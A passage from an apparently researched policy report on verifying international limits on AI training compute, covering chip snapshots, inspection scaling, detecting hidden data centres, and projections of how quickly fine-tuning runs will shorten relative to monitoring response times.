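- The 13-minute run on 16 H100s uses 3.4 chip-hours, so it has about a 1.4% chance of leaving a single snapshot.
- The 21-hour run on the same chips uses 337 chip-hours and has about a 75% chance of leaving at least one. If the owner has 1,000 chips and inspectors check 20, their chance of finding one is under 3%.
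- Ai2's 21-day run would leave about 470.

More frequent snapshots would help, but each one interrupts the chip, and in a large run the other chips may have to wait for that chip. A 95% chance of recording the 13-minute run would require taking snapshots more than 200 times as often.

Global enforcement also gets harder as the limit falls. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. At MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, the same formula gives about 23 million inspections a year, more than two per chip, and about 23,000 inspectors.

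Shavit leaves small-scale training out of the scheme while acknowledging that fine-tuning a large model can cause serious harm. Apart from the objection to policing personal computers, covering small runs would be difficult in practice because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023. Many of these chips lack the security features that trustworthy snapshots require, and governments may be unable to find them all. Runs small enough to fit on those chips would escape detection however well the rest of the system worked.

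### Finding chips that nobody declared

Snapshots, power meters and on-site inspectors help only if officials know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations in monitored facilities, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden facilities. They ask which of these would fail first if violations came to require less computation.

They expect the first two to hold up fairly well. Officials who can't tell what a monitored facility is doing can have its power cut off. New chips come from very few factories, and one company, ASML, makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, so governments could follow each chip from production or halt production altogether. Hidden facilities are harder because officials have to find something whose existence they may not suspect, and smaller ones look more and more like ordinary buildings:

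| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Satellite images can reliably detect only data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from a test of software that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis from public research. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially if they combine images with other evidence.

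Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 MW stands out, but millions of medium-sized businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s.

Sales records can narrow the search, although they don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out a government actively concealing a facility as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

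A facility far too small for satellites to recognise could therefore do a lot of fine-tuning. At MIRI's speed, 1,000 H100s could finish the billion-token job in about seven minutes and reach the compute limit on post-training in 28 hours. MIRI says that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, but it set the registration limit there because a higher one would allow faster violations and a much lower one would be even harder to enforce.

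### Is verification workable?

Researchers disagree about how soon governments could check each other's compliance. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but that a few years of serious effort could change this. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres, and that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty must also cover.

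The main political obstacle is secrecy. A country can prove it is obeying the rules by opening its data centres, but this may expose its weights, its users' data or its military plans. MIRI's draft relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access, because owners might get around remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that this access could leak sensitive information. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if it has nothing to hide about its training runs.

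Harack and colleagues reply that inspectors need to learn only whether a computation followed the rules. In their design, hardware in each data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a code that locks in a record of the data and software the chips used without revealing either. The owner later submits the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Computers there check that the data matches the code and report only whether the run complied. Some leading chips already have features that could produce these codes, and devices attached to the network could produce them too. Harack and colleagues think governments might deploy equipment outside the chips after as little as several months of concentrated work, but they say the cost and difficulty of installing the network version at scale remain uncertain.

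In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues take a similar view but put more weight on having several independent methods. They describe six: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A violator would have to defeat all of them. The three methods based on people could start soonest, though their effectiveness is unclear. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

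The objection that governments could hide chips is harder to answer. A neutral data centre can check only the work submitted to it, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that without a way to find hidden sites, a treaty would monitor only the chips that governments choose to show. Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence services to expose false declarations. Baker and colleagues also treat the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task, but they limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which are much easier to find than a typical fine-tuning run.

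MIRI replies that secret projects involve too many people to stay secret. Training a frontier model in secret would take tens of thousands of unregistered clusters, each visited by technicians who could report it in return for protection and asylum. This is a strong argument about frontier training, and it makes the optimists' timetable more plausible for the projects they have in mind. But it hardly applies to fine-tuning, because one or two people with 16 chips and a published model could finish the billion-token job in a day. The job is also legal under MIRI's draft, so they would have no reason to hide it.

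## Will the time available shrink or grow as hardware improves?

A given fine-tuning job will probably take less time as hardware improves, because the same money buys faster chips each year. The largest runs may still get longer, since developers keep increasing the computation they use and can choose how many chips to spread it over.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) shows how much that choice matters. Its RL runs took about seven days for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 H800s, and about ten days for a 32-billion-parameter model on 64. The larger model was 21 times the size, but its run took less than one and a half times as long, partly because it used four times as many chips.

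### A limit of about nine months

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how fast the largest language-model runs were lengthening and when that growth would stop paying off:

| Quantity | Central estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of frontier training runs | Grows 1.4 times a year | 1.3–1.5 |
| Hardware performance per dollar | Grows 1.35 times a year | 1.25–1.47 |
| Computation needed for a given capability | Falls 3 times a year | 2–6 |
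| Longest worthwhile run | 8.6 months | 6.1–14.2 |
| Date when runs reach that length | May 2027 | August 2025 to September 2029 |

The limit comes from an argument by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer has a fixed sum for chips and wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting early leaves more time for training, while starting late allows the developer to buy better chips and use better methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, a run of L years delivers useful computation in proportion to

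**L × e^(−g × L)**

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates give g = ln(1.35) + ln(3) = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

A run a few months longer or shorter than this length loses little useful computation. By the same formula, a 12-month run delivers 94% as much useful computation as the best run, and a three-month run delivers 67%. A two-year run delivers only 46%, because its chips and methods are two years old by the end.

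The limit on run length depends heavily on what improves and what the developer can change during the run. Sevilla and colleagues put it at 3.6 years if only hardware improves, and at 6.5 months if methods also improve and budgets grow. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer also buys new chips during the run, which gave a limit of 10.2 months.

More recent estimates of progress would lower the limit. Epoch AI now estimates that performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year, which gives a limit of 8.0 months if methods still improve threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better methods and data cut the computation needed about tenfold a year, which would lower the limit to 4.4 months. But a developer can adopt some improvements, such as better data, partway through a run, so it would not lose all the benefit by starting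 early.

### Do developers actually plan this way?

Critics tested the theory in 2023 against records of 95 past training runs and found that it described developers' decisions badly. The average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old and offered about half the performance per dollar of the best available. Few developers seem to have timed their runs to use the newest hardware. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so a short delay usually gains nothing. A developer keeps its chips after a run, so buying them shortly before a deadline wastes less money than the theory assumes.

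The critics still considered most of the calculated limits plausible, because the longest run in their data lasted six months. Epoch AI replied that developers mostly seem to weigh the gains from more training against the drawbacks of releasing a model late. It still expected about a year to be the practical limit on training runs while chips and methods improve at their recent pace.

Individual run lengths give some reason to doubt that frontier runs are about to reach nine months. Epoch AI lists six models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, published between March 2023 and February 2025. All took between 89 and 104 days to train, with no upward trend. xAI's Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but took 90 days to train, compared with 95 for GPT-4. The sample is small and ends in early 2025. If run lengths grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from Grok 3's 90 days, they would reach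 8.6 months in spring 2028.

Among fine-tuning runs, only the longest RL projects come near the limit. Ai2's 21-day run could become 12 times longer before reaching it. Training OpenAI Five, a game-playing system, with RL took 296 days in total, so very long RL projects are possible. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others expected their rapid growth in RL computation to run into infrastructure limits within a year or two.

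Sevilla and colleagues expect short runs for small jobs on rented chips. A customer who needs a small share of a provider's chips has good reason to wait until just before the deadline, then train briefly on many of them. Most fine-tuning fits that description.

### A 24-hour job in 2028

Take a fine-tuning job that lasts 24 hours in 2026 on chips bought for a fixed sum. At Epoch AI's latest rate for hardware, the same sum spent in 2028 would cut the time to

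**24 ÷ 1.49² = 10.8 hours.**

The 90% interval for the hardware rate, 1.36 to 1.66, gives a range of 8.7 to 13 hours. Actual progress over two years could be less steady. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300.

Epoch AI's figures also compare peak speeds, but real speeds depend on memory, networking and software. The fivefold speedup in MLPerf's fine-tuning results with eight chips overstates progress per dollar, because newer chips cost more.

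Better training methods could shorten the job further. If each year they halved the computation needed for the same result, the job would take 2.7 hours in 2028. That rate is an assumption, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on it.

| Yearly fall in computation from better methods | Run length in 2028 | Range from the hardware interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 hours | 8.7–13 hours |
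| 1.5 times | 4.8 hours | 3.9–5.8 hours |
| 2 times | 2.7 hours | 2.2–3.2 hours |
| 3 times | 72 minutes | 58–86 minutes |
| 10 times | 6.5 minutes | 5.2–7.8 minutes |

People who rent chips may see less improvement, because rental prices have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Someone with a fixed hourly budget could afford 28% fewer chips, so a 24-hour job would take about 33 hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a smaller rise for short-term rentals of the group of chips that includes the H100, from a median of $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026.

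Running 16 H100s for 24 hours still costs only about $900 at the March contract price, so availability could be a bigger obstacle than cost. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked were sold out. While such shortages last, a customer that providers don't know may struggle to get enough chips to shorten a run.

### Why the rate for pretraining may not apply

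Better software can run the same fine-tuning job more efficiently, but the job still requires the same basic arithmetic. An operator can save more if they want a particular result and are free to change the model, the data or the training method.

The size of those savings is uncertain because the evidence comes mostly from pretraining. *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that developers publish too little about the computation they use after pretraining for anyone to calculate a reliable trend. Its guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, includes post-training. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year for post-training, without explaining it.

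Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. In one set of experiments in the article, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, though the experiments were all far smaller than that. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers have to test such a method at several sizes to know how much computation it will save. A rate of improvement measured on frontier pretraining could therefore greatly overstate the gain for a job thousands of times smaller.

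Improvements in data may carry over better to fine-tuning. The Epoch AI article suggests that better data, including the outputs of a stronger model, accounts for much of the apparent progress in methods. Its example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. Tang and colleagues' worked solutions had a similar use in fine-tuning.

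An operator who copies leading developers might benefit from especially fast progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. The figure of 60 is an average across capability levels, using weights the author chose, and it concerns whole models, so it would be a poor basis for predicting how long a fine-tuning run takes. It is more cautious to assume that the computation needed halves each year, though nobody has measured whether fine-tuning has improved even that fast.

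### What could make runs longer

Larger base models need more computation per token. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If developers split that growth equally between active parameters and training data, the number of active parameters would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year.

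Fine-tuning the latest model on the same number of tokens would then take five times as much arithmetic after two years. Even with faster chips, the 24-hour job would take 54 hours in 2028 if methods did not improve. That estimate is probably too high, because mixture-of-experts designs limit the number of active parameters and developers now spend much of their computation on RL. An operator who needed only today's level of ability could also choose a smaller model.

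RL runs take longer when models write longer answers. *Frontier Learning* (2026) compares ways of choosing problems for a model as it improves. On one set of puzzles, 500 steps took 18.7 hours with one method and 28.5 hours with another, under which answers averaged 1,426 tokens. The paper's own method also took longer than the first on those puzzles, but produced better results than it even when stopped at 18.7 hours. A better method may therefore reach a useful checkpoint sooner even if its full run takes longer.

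Training agents on long tasks could add much more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which agents completed about 80% of software tasks that take an expert 30 minutes, and the length of tasks they could complete was doubling every seven months. The website Globaia reports more recent measurements by the evaluation organisation METR in which, by April 2026, agents completed half of the tasks that take a person roughly 17 hours, with that length doubling every 129 days. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An agent may finish these tasks much sooner than a person would.

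Still, if each of 500 steps includes an attempt lasting an hour, a synchronous run takes at least 21 days. If the agent spends 40 minutes of that hour waiting for programs and tests to finish, chips that generate text twice as fast would shorten the attempt only to 50 minutes, and the run to about 17 days. Asynchronous training that allowed rollouts to be up to 16 updates old could cut the 21-day minimum to about 31 hours.

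Generating rollouts is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score with a finished model has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Operators can use these savings to generate more rollouts at once, but this does not make the slowest one finish sooner. They may also spend the savings on harder tasks, and the run could then take as long as before.

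### More people could do it

Operators need less time and money when someone has already published a capable model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity skills. At the end of 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that open models have caught up with each new generation of closed models in half the time they took with the previous one, though SemiAnalysis chose which models to compare.

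Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But if total capacity doubled every ten months, as it has for NVIDIA's chips, the capacity held by everyone else still more than tripled over that period.

Much of the concentrated capacity is for rent, so providers have records of their customers, but those records may not identify the person running a job. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up rented clusters and subletting them during the shortage. The provider might then know only the name of the customer who sublet the chips to others.

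Rules based on cluster size also cover less of the risk as chips get cheaper. At the current rate of improvement, computing capacity equal to 16 H100s, which MIRI's draft agreement leaves unregistered, would cost about $150,000 in 2028, down from $500,000 in 2025.

### Is monitoring speeding up too?

Companies publish too few response times to calculate a comparable trend for monitoring. Checking whether a run is authorised and deciding what to do are the slow steps, and better chips do not speed them up. Faster sensors would save little time. Legal deadlines stay the same until legislators change them.

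In 2026, the imaginary company with a total delay of 2 hours 40 minutes can stop the 24-hour job with more than 21 hours to spare. If hardware improves as expected and better methods halve the computation needed each year, it would have about two minutes to spare in 2028. If it detected the run immediately instead of after 30 minutes, it would have 32 minutes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that, as chips and methods improve, inspectors must monitor more computing capacity to detect the training of equally capable models. If methods improved threefold a year, a limit of 10²³ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²² after two years to restrict the same capability. Under Shavit's inspection scheme, the lower limit would require about nine times as many chip inspections for the same total computing capacity.

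Replacing old chips could help inspectors. New flagship NVIDIA chips have made up most of the company's installed computing power within three years of release. If manufacturers built secure logging into the next generation, most capacity could have it about three years later. Small jobs could still run on the older chips.

### Which estimates matter most

For a fixed job, the greatest uncertainty is how quickly fine-tuning methods improve. The projected time for 2028 is 10.8 hours if methods don't improve and 72 minutes if they improve threefold each year, a ninefold difference. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's hardware estimate changes the result by a factor of only about 1.5. The time also depends on how many chips an operator can get.

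For RL on long tasks, the forecast depends most on how long each attempt takes and how many updates can happen during it. Doubling the length of every attempt would offset about a year and nine months of hardware progress, even if all of that progress went into generating text faster. For the largest pretraining runs, the rate of improvement in methods again matters most. With current hardware trends, the best run length is 11 months if methods improve twofold a year and under three months if they improve fiftyfold a year.

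A yearly contest could reduce the uncertainty about fine-tuning time by fixing the base model and target score while letting entrants choose their data and methods. MLPerf's fine-tuning test cannot measure how much time those choices save, because all entrants must use LoRA and the same dataset.
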